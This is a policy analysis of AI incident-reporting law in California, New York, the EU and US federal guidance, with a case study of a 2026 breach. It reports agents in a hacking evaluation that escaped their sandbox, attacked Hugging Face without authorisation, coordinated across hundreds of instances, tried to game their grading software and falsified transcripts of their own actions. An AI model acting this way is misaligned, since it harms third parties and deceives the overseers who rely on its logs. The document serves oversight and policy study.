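Of the regimes in California, New York and the EU, only the EU's requires a developer to notify officials of a particular model because of its training compute. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The example cluster would pass the threshold on the third day, but a developer can estimate in advance that its model will meet it. If it planned the run more than two weeks before training, its notification should be due before training starts.

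It is less clear how far the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, then tests them against objections, including an exception for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exception narrow because it applies only to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A company would struggle to claim it for a model that writes code for commercial products, but would have a better argument for one that only runs AI experiments. That use may be among the most important for officials to know about.

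New York's register identifies which large frontier developers exist, and California has no equivalent. However, Kwon and Casper note that registration identifies the companies but not the systems they use internally. A developer that renews its statement every two years could train several models between renewals without any of them appearing in the register.

Both states also require developers to submit summaries of risk from internal use. In California, developers must send them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they notify Cal OES in writing.

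These summaries can be more informative than a compute figure because they concern what a model might do in a particular setting. Internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. A company may let them change its code or start training runs, which it would never let a customer's chatbot do. But Kwon and Casper find that neither state requires developers to include the underlying test results or provides for an independent check. Companies may also retrain internal models and connect them to new tools continuously, so a summary could be out of date a week after the company sends it. The laws don't specify which changes to a model require an update between reports.

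The federal government now relies on voluntary disclosure. A June 2026 executive order includes a process for companies to disclose "covered frontier models" before public release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier outline would have given officials 90 days to assess a model, but the final order gives them less time, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early disclosure could help officials schedule tests, but a company can decline to take part, and a model may already have been in internal use for months before its release.

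| Notice | When it is due | What officials learn | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule of 2024, not in force | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months | Large runs and clusters, then security measures and test results | Federal Register |
| EU notification | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of its becoming known that the model will | That a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations | AI Act, Article 52 |
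| New York registration | Before operating as a large frontier developer, then every two years | Which large developers exist | New York Legislature |
| California internal-use summary | Every three months by default | The developer's own view of catastrophic risk from internal use | California Legislature |

### Reports on automated AI research

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring much more detailed reports on companies' internal use of AI systems to do AI research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the paper's 22 co-authors, as are staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They are concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that years of progress take months or less. Companies use such systems internally first, so outsiders might not notice the change. According to the paper, existing mandatory reporting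 either covers this use inadequately or does not specify which measurements to report.

Under the proposal, companies would report to governments and outside auditors what share of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient. They would also explain how they supervise AI systems that do research, how they decide to give those systems a larger role, and what incidents have occurred. To help officials judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, companies would report how they divide research spending among people, computation for experiments, and computation to run the AI systems that do research.

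The spending figures matter because of an unsettled question in the economics of research. Chan and colleagues use a standard model in which software quality, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the amount of research labour, λ is how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software provides more labour, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

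The best available estimates, by Ho and Whitfill, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. But in two of them the 90% interval extends well below 1, so we can't tell from these estimates whether progress would speed up or slow down. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers. The companies know how many people and chips did the work, and spending reports would give officials those numbers.

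The same model suggests that quarterly reports may be too infrequent. Using average estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and a first doubling of software quality in 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be more than ten times faster after about 17 months. This assumes that AI does all the research and that no shortage of chips or data slows it. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the last four of the nine doublings in their calculation together take a little over three months. Software quality could therefore rise about sixteenfold between two quarterly reports. If reports are to detect an intelligence explosion, companies will have to file them more often as progress accelerates.

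Companies can produce at least some of these numbers. According to Anthropic, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% in August. But this is Anthropic's own measure, and without a standard definition, the same figure from another company could mean something quite different. Chan and colleagues also describe voluntary reporting across the industry as incomplete and uneven.

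Chan and colleagues suggest focusing the duty on companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed some meaningful level of it, but leave the choice of threshold to policymakers. Beyond reports, they suggest having outsiders test systems before internal use or placing auditors inside companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at nuclear plants. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has separately asked Congress to legislate for transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would advise officials and companies on the subject.

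### Secrecy, security and legal authority

Companies have good reason to worry about what these filings reveal to competitors. A competitor could use a training-run notification to guess when the next model was coming, and a breakdown of research spending would show where the company expected to find improvements. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish what companies submit unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. California's SB 53 requires officials who pass incident reports to other parts of government to "strongly consider" risks to national security, trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity, according to the text at Counsel Stack.

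Confidentiality makes the system hard to evaluate, as the 2024 survey showed. Officials could reduce the problem by publishing totals, such as the number of companies that filed and the number of runs they planned, without naming the companies. But if only two or three companies filed, competitors might still be able to identify them.

Collecting these reports also makes the government a target for theft. Under the 2023 order, the files would have contained the locations of the country's largest AI clusters and descriptions of how companies guarded their model weights. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Its two-step procedure would have helped, since the first email needed to identify only the planned activity, and the details would follow in a form that BIS prescribed. Officials could reduce the risk further by reading the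 most sensitive material, such as security plans, at the company's offices without keeping a copy.

The legal objection to the 2023 order is that a law about defence production is an awkward basis for a general AI safety duty. Such a law is better suited to questions about supply and security than to a model that might harm the public but has little to do with defence. An order is also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office. Congress could fix both problems by passing a statute. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, advised the Trump administration to prepare to require reports of training runs if needed, but did not ask for an immediate mandate.

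State laws face a different challenge, based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A December 2025 executive order told federal officials to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing AI developers to disclose or report information (Federal Register, 2025). The order cannot repeal those laws by itself. A requirement to report dates and chip counts confidentially seems easier to defend than a requirement to publish opinions about catastrophic risk, because the company states facts to an official rather than expressing a view in public.

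The June 2026 order prohibits licensing and preclearance requirements, but it does not necessarily rule out requiring companies to give notice of training runs. The rule BIS proposed in 2024 would have required a company to report its run and answer questions, but would have let it start training without permission.

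## Which events must be reported: harm, near misses and loss of control

A trigger threshold is the test that decides which events a covered developer must report. The law needs one because incident reports depend on something going wrong, which makes them harder to predict than other reports. Quarterly summaries are due on set dates, and a developer can tell from its own compute estimates when it must notify the EU of a large model. California, New York and the EU mostly require an incident report only after an event has injured people or damaged property. In October 2026, three US federal agencies published definitions that require no harm, but developers don't have to follow them.

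### California's test

SB 53 calls a reportable event a critical safety incident. The California Legislature gave the term four alternative meanings, or limbs. Put as a logical test, a developer must report an event if:

(W and I) or C or (L and I) or (D and R and not E)

- W: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them
- L: loss of control of a frontier model
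- I: death or bodily injury as a result
- C: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- D: a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
- R: a demonstration, through that deception, of materially increased catastrophic risk
- E: an evaluation designed to elicit the deception

California does not require developers to report stolen weights or loss of control by itself, but either becomes reportable if it leads to even one injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell the state unless the theft led to an injury. The developer might never learn of the injury, because the thieves would run the model on their own machines.

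Limb C, which covers catastrophe, has a much higher threshold. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

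If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's records without injuring anybody, the developer would have to report this only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the last category describes. The damage would be too small for the catastrophe category, and the other harm categories require an injury.

The deception clause is the only part of the definition that can require a report before harm occurs, and it is narrow. The model has to deceive its developer, so lying to a customer or a stranger does not count. An agent that finds an unguarded route to the internet and uses it may not have deceived anyone. The exception for evaluations is also narrow. It covers only those designed to elicit this kind of deception, so it probably wouldn't apply if an agent falsified its logs during an ordinary hacking test.

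The Legislature did not define "materially increased" risk or "loss of control", so each developer has to decide whether an event shows that its own model is materially more dangerous. Two developers could in good faith reach different answers about the same event.

SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The law's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, so that a theft leading to property damage also counts, but this definition only helps decide which employees those provisions cover. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly treats it as the trigger for reporting.

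### New York, the EU and the OECD

New York's final text adopts California's definition of a safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version tied safety incidents to critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. Because the two states now share a definition, a developer can classify an event once for both.

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

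- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition sets no numerical threshold for any type of harm. Destroying $900 million worth of bank records would very probably be serious harm to property, so a developer covered by both the EU and California laws might have to report it to the EU but not to California. A near miss does not meet the EU definition.

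The EU test covers more kinds of harm than California's but is harder for developers to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that the fundamental-rights part works as a trigger only if somebody lists the relevant obligations in EU law, decides what would infringe each one, and finds signs of infringement that a developer could see in its own data. Developers also have no agreed measure of "serious harm" to health. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also describes the Act as not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

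The European Commission has tried to clarify the term by opening a consultation on draft guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance is for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, who have a separate duty to report to national authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), and the Commission does not appear to have published the final guidance. Frontier developers report under a different article, so the guidance would not govern them directly, but it would still help them because both duties use the same definition.

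The EU also has a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to identify, assess and reduce systemic risks, partly by reporting incidents. Its safety chapter lists four high-risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. The Code can include commitments that go beyond the law, but it can't change the Act's definition of a serious incident. If an agent escaped its developer's control and harmed nobody, the event would fall under the Code's loss-of-control area but still might not be a serious incident under the Act.

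The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar definition without the word "serious". It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A "series of events" can also count as an incident, so the definition can cover harm that builds up gradually. The OECD intends the definition as a global benchmark, and developers have no duty to report under it.

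### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the federal standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It takes a different approach by defining an "SI control incident" by what an agent did, whether or not it caused harm. SI stands for super intelligence, which an executive order told federal agencies to use in place of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

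A control incident occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise limits defining its task or keeping humans in charge. These limits may be implicit, so an agent that emails a stranger during a coding task might cause a control incident even if nobody told it not to send email.

Under the federal definition, a control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a firewall stopped an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, that would probably count as a near miss.

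An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it. This excludes ordinary misuse, such as when an operator tells an agent to break into a network. NIST, NSA and CISA also treat an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, or from a backdoor that someone planted in the model. An action that a human mistake made possible can still be a control incident, such as when an engineer leaves a connection open and the agent exploits it without instruction.

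In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company calls the exclusion of prompt injection and backdoors a blind spot. He has a point, despite his commercial interest, because a business whose files an agent has deleted suffers the same loss whether the agent acted alone or followed a hidden instruction.

The agencies' distinction makes more sense for learning what went wrong. A cybersecurity incident targets an information system, whereas a control incident originates in the AI system. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden text needs better defences against attackers, and one that breaks out unprompted may need different training. NIST may also separate the two in its wider guidance. It is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions,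 according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

However, a law that copied the federal definition could let developers delay reporting. When engineers first notice an agent somewhere it should not be, they may not know whether hidden text sent it there. If the duty to report depended on the answer, a developer could wait until its investigation ended. A law could avoid this by requiring a report of any significant breach of an operator's limits, even if the developer does not yet know who or what instructed the agent.

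The table applies the definitions to five invented events. The answers follow from the wording and are not rulings by any authority.

| Event | California and New York | EU AI Act | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights, with no known injury | Not reportable | Probably not a serious incident | Cybersecurity incident, not a control incident |
| An agent escapes by itself and destroys $900 million worth of records | Reportable only under the deception limb | Very probably a serious incident | Control incident |
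| An agent escapes by itself and does no damage | Reportable only under the deception limb | Probably not a serious incident | Control incident |
| A user tells an agent to hack a company, and it steals files | Not reportable unless the harm is catastrophic or causes injury through loss of control | Serious incident only if the harm is serious | Not a control incident |
| A firewall stops an agent from escaping | Reportable only under the deception limb | Not a serious incident | Control near miss |

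Developers have no specific duty to report the events in the last column. According to National Law Review, the agencies ask developers to meet their legal reporting obligations and then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses.

### Early triggers and clear triggers

Legislators who write a reporting trigger have to choose between certainty and speed. A harm trigger gives developers a clear rule, because deaths and large losses are fairly easy to recognise, but officials hear about the fault only after it has done damage. A precursor trigger, which requires developers to report warning signs, can alert officials in time to prevent the damage, but most warning signs lead to nothing.

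False alarms accumulate quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer's monitors pick up 1,000 anomalies in a year, such as unexpected network requests, and 20 of them are real precursors of a serious incident. A test that catches 90% of real precursors and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would flag 18 real precursors and 49 false alarms.

Real precursors reported: 0.90 × 20 = 18

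False alarms reported: 0.05 × 980 = 49

Total reports: 18 + 49 = 67

Although the test seems accurate, only 27% of the reports concern real precursors to harm, because harmless anomalies far outnumber dangerous ones. The test also misses two of the 20 precursors. A harm-only trigger would produce no reports until one of the 20 led to harm.

If the developer used a stricter test that caught 60% of real precursors and wrongly flagged only 1% of other anomalies, the authority would receive about 22 reports, 12 of them about real precursors. Officials would have two-thirds less to read but would never hear about the other eight of the 20 real precursors. False alarms would make up a larger share of reports if precursors were rarer. With only two among the 1,000 anomalies, the original test would produce about 52 reports, about 50 of them false alarms.

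The early trigger still looks worthwhile for a small number of companies. If an official spends a day on each of the 67 reports, finding each real precursor takes less than four days' work. That is a small effort if even one of them would have ended in a death or a major break-in. But a large company's monitors could raise 100,000 anomalies, and at the same rates it would file 6,700 reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a high volume of alerts already burdens the company staff who check them, and that wider reporting duties would add to authorities' workload too, particularly if officials read each report by hand.

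A law can reduce noise in reporting by naming specific events that must always be reported. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, for example, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Officials do not have to estimate how likely the case is to start an epidemic.

Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. They argue for reporting before harm occurs when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the cause and the resulting harm. Theft of model weights can meet all three conditions. It can meet the third because the developer sees the theft while the victims, who may be in another country, see only the attack.

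Such a list works best for events that a developer can verify. Whether someone has copied a file of weights is a question of fact, although a skilled thief may leave little trace. "Loss of control" is much vaguer, since it could mean an agent that nobody can shut down or one that ignored an instruction for ten seconds before an engineer stopped it. The federal definition is more specific because it depends on whether an agent compromised particular limits, but the word "significant" still leaves the developer some discretion.

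Others would require reports of all incidents, whatever their severity, as well as near misses. Sidhu and colleagues attribute this view to Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, who proposed a mandatory regime in 2025. One argument for it is that harms that look trivial individually can be serious in total. But it would also produce more unimportant reports than any other option, and a legislature that chose it would need to pay for enough staff to read the reports.

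### Events in training and testing

Agents often have more freedom in training and testing than in products, so a reporting duty that began only when a model went on sale would miss much of what officials need to know. The federal definition of a control incident expressly covers an agent's development, evaluation and use, but the laws in force are less clear about which stages they cover.

In California, a report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use, so the duty to report can apply to a model that no customer has used. But the duty covers only incidents that involve frontier models, and a model may misbehave before its training passes the state's compute threshold. Suppose this happens halfway through a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, at 7.5 × 10^25. The company is already a frontier developer, because the law counts the compute it intends to use, but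 it could argue that the unfinished model is not yet a frontier model. That argument might fail, because SB 53 also refers to a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model counts as one from the start of training.

The EU AI Act's coverage of incidents during testing is disputed. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, experts therefore doubted that the Act applied to the Hugging Face breach and similar events in cybersecurity tests. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, coverage might depend on whether the agent reached a server in Paris or one in Texas, even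 if the developer's mistake was the same.

A good definition would cover training and testing without requiring a report every time a model tries something odd. Developers deliberately test models in situations where the models may cheat or try to escape, and an attempt that stays inside the test can be what the researchers wanted to see. SB 53 excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. A broader rule could exclude any behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, as long as the model stayed within the test's boundaries.

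### Causation

Harm triggers also require a link between the model and the harm. The EU definition accepts an indirect link. California requires a "material" contribution to a catastrophe and excludes information that the public could already find elsewhere in substantially similar form. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without the suspected cause. For an AI model, the answer may be in chat logs that only the developer holds, or it may be impossible to determine.

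Gomez and colleagues applied their eight criteria for escalating incidents to ten cases. They escalated five to the top level, which calls for international coordination, gave two a lower-level alert and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Investigators had not confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Discarding the case was right if no chatbot helped him, but otherwise it meant missing a warning about weapons.

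Another case was excluded because the AI had not caused the harm, which was a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the person who later carried it out, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. A legal definition based on harm caused by AI would also leave out such warnings, so lawmakers who wanted them reported would need to create a separate duty to report threats by users.

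Developers can report an incident without being certain of its cause. The first of the eight criteria records how confident the assessor is that AI was a factor, and some public incident databases label a cause as "known" or "potential". A reporting law could also allow for uncertainty by requiring developers to report on reasonable suspicion and later confirm or withdraw the report.

### Repeated failures and harm that builds up

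If a fault in a test environment lets agents out in 40 separate runs before anybody notices, it could be counted as one incident or 40. Sidhu and colleagues list this choice among the field's unsolved problems. Counting every run helps researchers measure how often agents escape, but an engineer repairing the fault needs only one report. If one company files 40 reports and another files one for the same kind of fault, the first will look far more dangerous in any official count.

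A sensible rule would require one report for all events with the same cause, including the number of events. California lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so they could update the number. But developers may not know at first that two events share a cause, so the authority would have to merge some reports later.

How incidents are counted also determines whether harm reaches a threshold. California's definition of a catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident". If the same flaw in a model cost 1,000 businesses $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion. But the developer could claim that these were 1,000 separate incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold, and that it didn't have to report any of them.

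The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. Its rules also use several moderate thresholds, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, and a cost above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues suggest similarly combining AI incidents that share a technical fault, model capability or context and occur within a set period.

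They tested the idea on non-consensual sexualised images of people that users made with the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak. One image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, but they rated the whole series four or five. Assessing each image separately would have missed the severity of the series.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so they are hard to treat as incidents even when cases are combined. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not show that ChatGPT caused their condition. If the law treated these cases as one continuing incident, OpenAI would always be over the reporting threshold, and officials would learn nothing new from its report. But the law might never require a report if it considered each conversation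 separately.

Banks face a similar problem with fraud, which never stops. They monitor losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For a chatbot, a regulator might require a report if the 0.07% rose above, say, 0.09%. Gomez and colleagues favour this approach but say companies would first need common definitions and continuous measurements. At present OpenAI and Anthropic publish occasional studies of related but different problems, so nobody can combine their figures or set one baseline for both.

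### Severity tiers

If a law has only one threshold, events just below it don't have to be reported. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. Few people would call that minor, but it would fall far below California's figures of 50 people seriously injured or $1 billion in damage.

Severity tiers let a law require less reporting for minor events without ignoring them. A developer might send a short notice about a blocked escape, a fuller report about an escape that did no damage, and an urgent report about an injury. In the earlier example, the 49 false alarms would be much less burdensome if each required a paragraph instead of a full investigation.

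The tiers should reflect potential harm as well as actual harm. Security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and gained access in under three minutes. It held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in to other services. Gomez and colleagues scored the actual harm at two or three out of five and the potential harm at four or five. A scale based only on actual harm would have ranked the incident lower, even though an attacker could have found the database as easily as the researchers did.

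But potential harm is harder to score than actual harm, and developers have a reason to score it low. Existing scales also handle some actual harms badly. In the Grok and ChatGPT cases, several kinds of harm each scored three, but none reached four, the threshold for escalation. The scale could not add up harms of different kinds, so escalating these cases seems to have required judgement as well as scores. The same team would also give harm to children and other vulnerable people more weight than a simple count of victims does.

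NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to set their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Until these federal agencies publish a common scale, one company may classify an incident as minor that another would treat as an emergency.

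## How the 2026 incidents fared under the thresholds in force

The first serious test of these definitions came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so a harm trigger would leave out an incident like this one.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. To measure their maximum ability, it had switched off safeguards that its products use.

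In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the start of the incident to 8 July, when agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. They ran code on 41 of the worker machines that handle its datasets, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

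Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the software that would grade them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that software worked.

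Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It connected them to the breach on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

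### The breach under SB 53

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law's text clearly supports him on three of the threshold's four parts.

The loss-of-control category comes closest to describing what happened. The agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and OpenAI did not connect them to the breach until a week after it ended. In ordinary language, OpenAI had lost control of them. But California requires a report of lost control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that it did. The model-weights category has the same injury requirement, so it is not met either, whether or not the agents accessed any weights.

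The catastrophe limb covers cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight, but its damage threshold was not met. Nothing published suggests damage close to $1 billion. Whether the remaining limb, deception, was met is less clear.

### The exclusion for evaluations

Some press accounts give a simpler reason why OpenAI had no duty to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local likewise says the duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation.

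California's statute excludes evaluations only in its provision on deception. If a model under test broke into a hospital's network and a patient died, the developer could not use the evaluation as a reason not to report the death.

Even in the deception clause, the exclusion probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. The exclusion would better fit an April case described by KQED, in which a researcher dared an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape its closed test environment. If Mythos had deceived Anthropic to get out, Anthropic could say it had asked for that kind of behavior.

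### The falsified logs

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so the public did not yet have the best evidence for the deception limb. Cal OES may have known more in private.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents extensively researched how to falsify, edit or delete the transcripts of their own actions. The agents wrongly believed that the grading software would read these transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. They developed a technique that made a transcript show one command when the agent had run another. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale.

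This may meet the deception limb, depending on how the limb is interpreted. Showing a false command is a deceptive technique on any normal reading, but it is less clear that the agents used it "against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. Their target was a grading program, and they were probably trying to improve their score, not to interfere with monitoring. On the other hand, OpenAI ran the grading program, and its staff would rely on the same transcripts to find out what the agents had done, so falsifying them would also mislead anyone who later read them for safety reasons. Much depends on whether "to subvert" refers to the agents' purpose or to the effect of what they did.

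The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute appears to require this of the deception itself, whereas OpenAI is describing the hacking when it calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation and a critical shift in security. The falsifications were small, and OpenAI says that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

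OpenAI therefore has a respectable argument that the deception limb did not require a report, though it is weaker than its arguments under the other three limbs. A cautious lawyer might well have advised reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Other American laws do little to fill the gap. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), federal securities rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. Neither duty depends on whether an AI model has escaped its developer's control, so a developer that sees alarming behaviour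 in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it.

### The breach under the EU rules

EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that on 23 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed receiving a notification from OpenAI but gave no details. The notification doesn't prove that OpenAI had a duty to send it. OpenAI was in the middle of a public scandal, and the Commission's enforcement powers were ten days from taking effect, so it had good reason to notify whether or not its lawyers thought it had to.

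The EU's definition of a serious incident fits the breach better than California's, because it includes serious harm to property without requiring an injury or a minimum loss. Intruders took control of production machines and copied private code, but it is debatable whether this was serious harm, since the victim contained the intrusion within days. If the agents had obtained personal data, the definition's fundamental-rights clause might also have applied. OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice. The Code strengthens the case for a report because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it sets a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

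The main objection is that the research model that did most of the hacking was never put on the market. The duty to report applies once a provider has put a model on the market, as The Next Web explains. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and another copied the rows from the private dataset into a public one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, the objection applies to only part of the incident. OpenAI could still invoke the Act's exemption for testing, though experts disagree about how much it covers.

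The Commission has acted as though its rules apply. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), it judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. It then sent requests for information to OpenAI about this breach and to Anthropic about a similar case.

OpenAI's other filings in the EU follow no obvious pattern. It submitted a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, although nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Within a few months, the company had therefore reported two incidents but not a third under the same definition. RubyGems may have been less serious, but outsiders cannot check how OpenAI decided which incidents to report.

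### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, but readers can check his claim against the bill.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

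- a covered model autonomously behaves in a way that no user requested
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights leak or escape
- technical or administrative controls critically fail
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm

The breach fits the first description easily and the third fairly well. SB 1047 did not require injury or deception. It exempted training and reasonable evaluation from some other duties, but not from reporting.

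It is unclear whether the breach met the requirement that an incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or something comparably grave. OpenAI could have argued that the breach showed how dangerous its models already were without making a catastrophe more likely. The stronger argument is that hundreds of agents with stolen credentials and administrator access to another company's systems increase the risk of serious damage for as long as they have that access. Wiener, who cites "the multiple state pathways", is probably right, but he sounds more certain than the wording allows.

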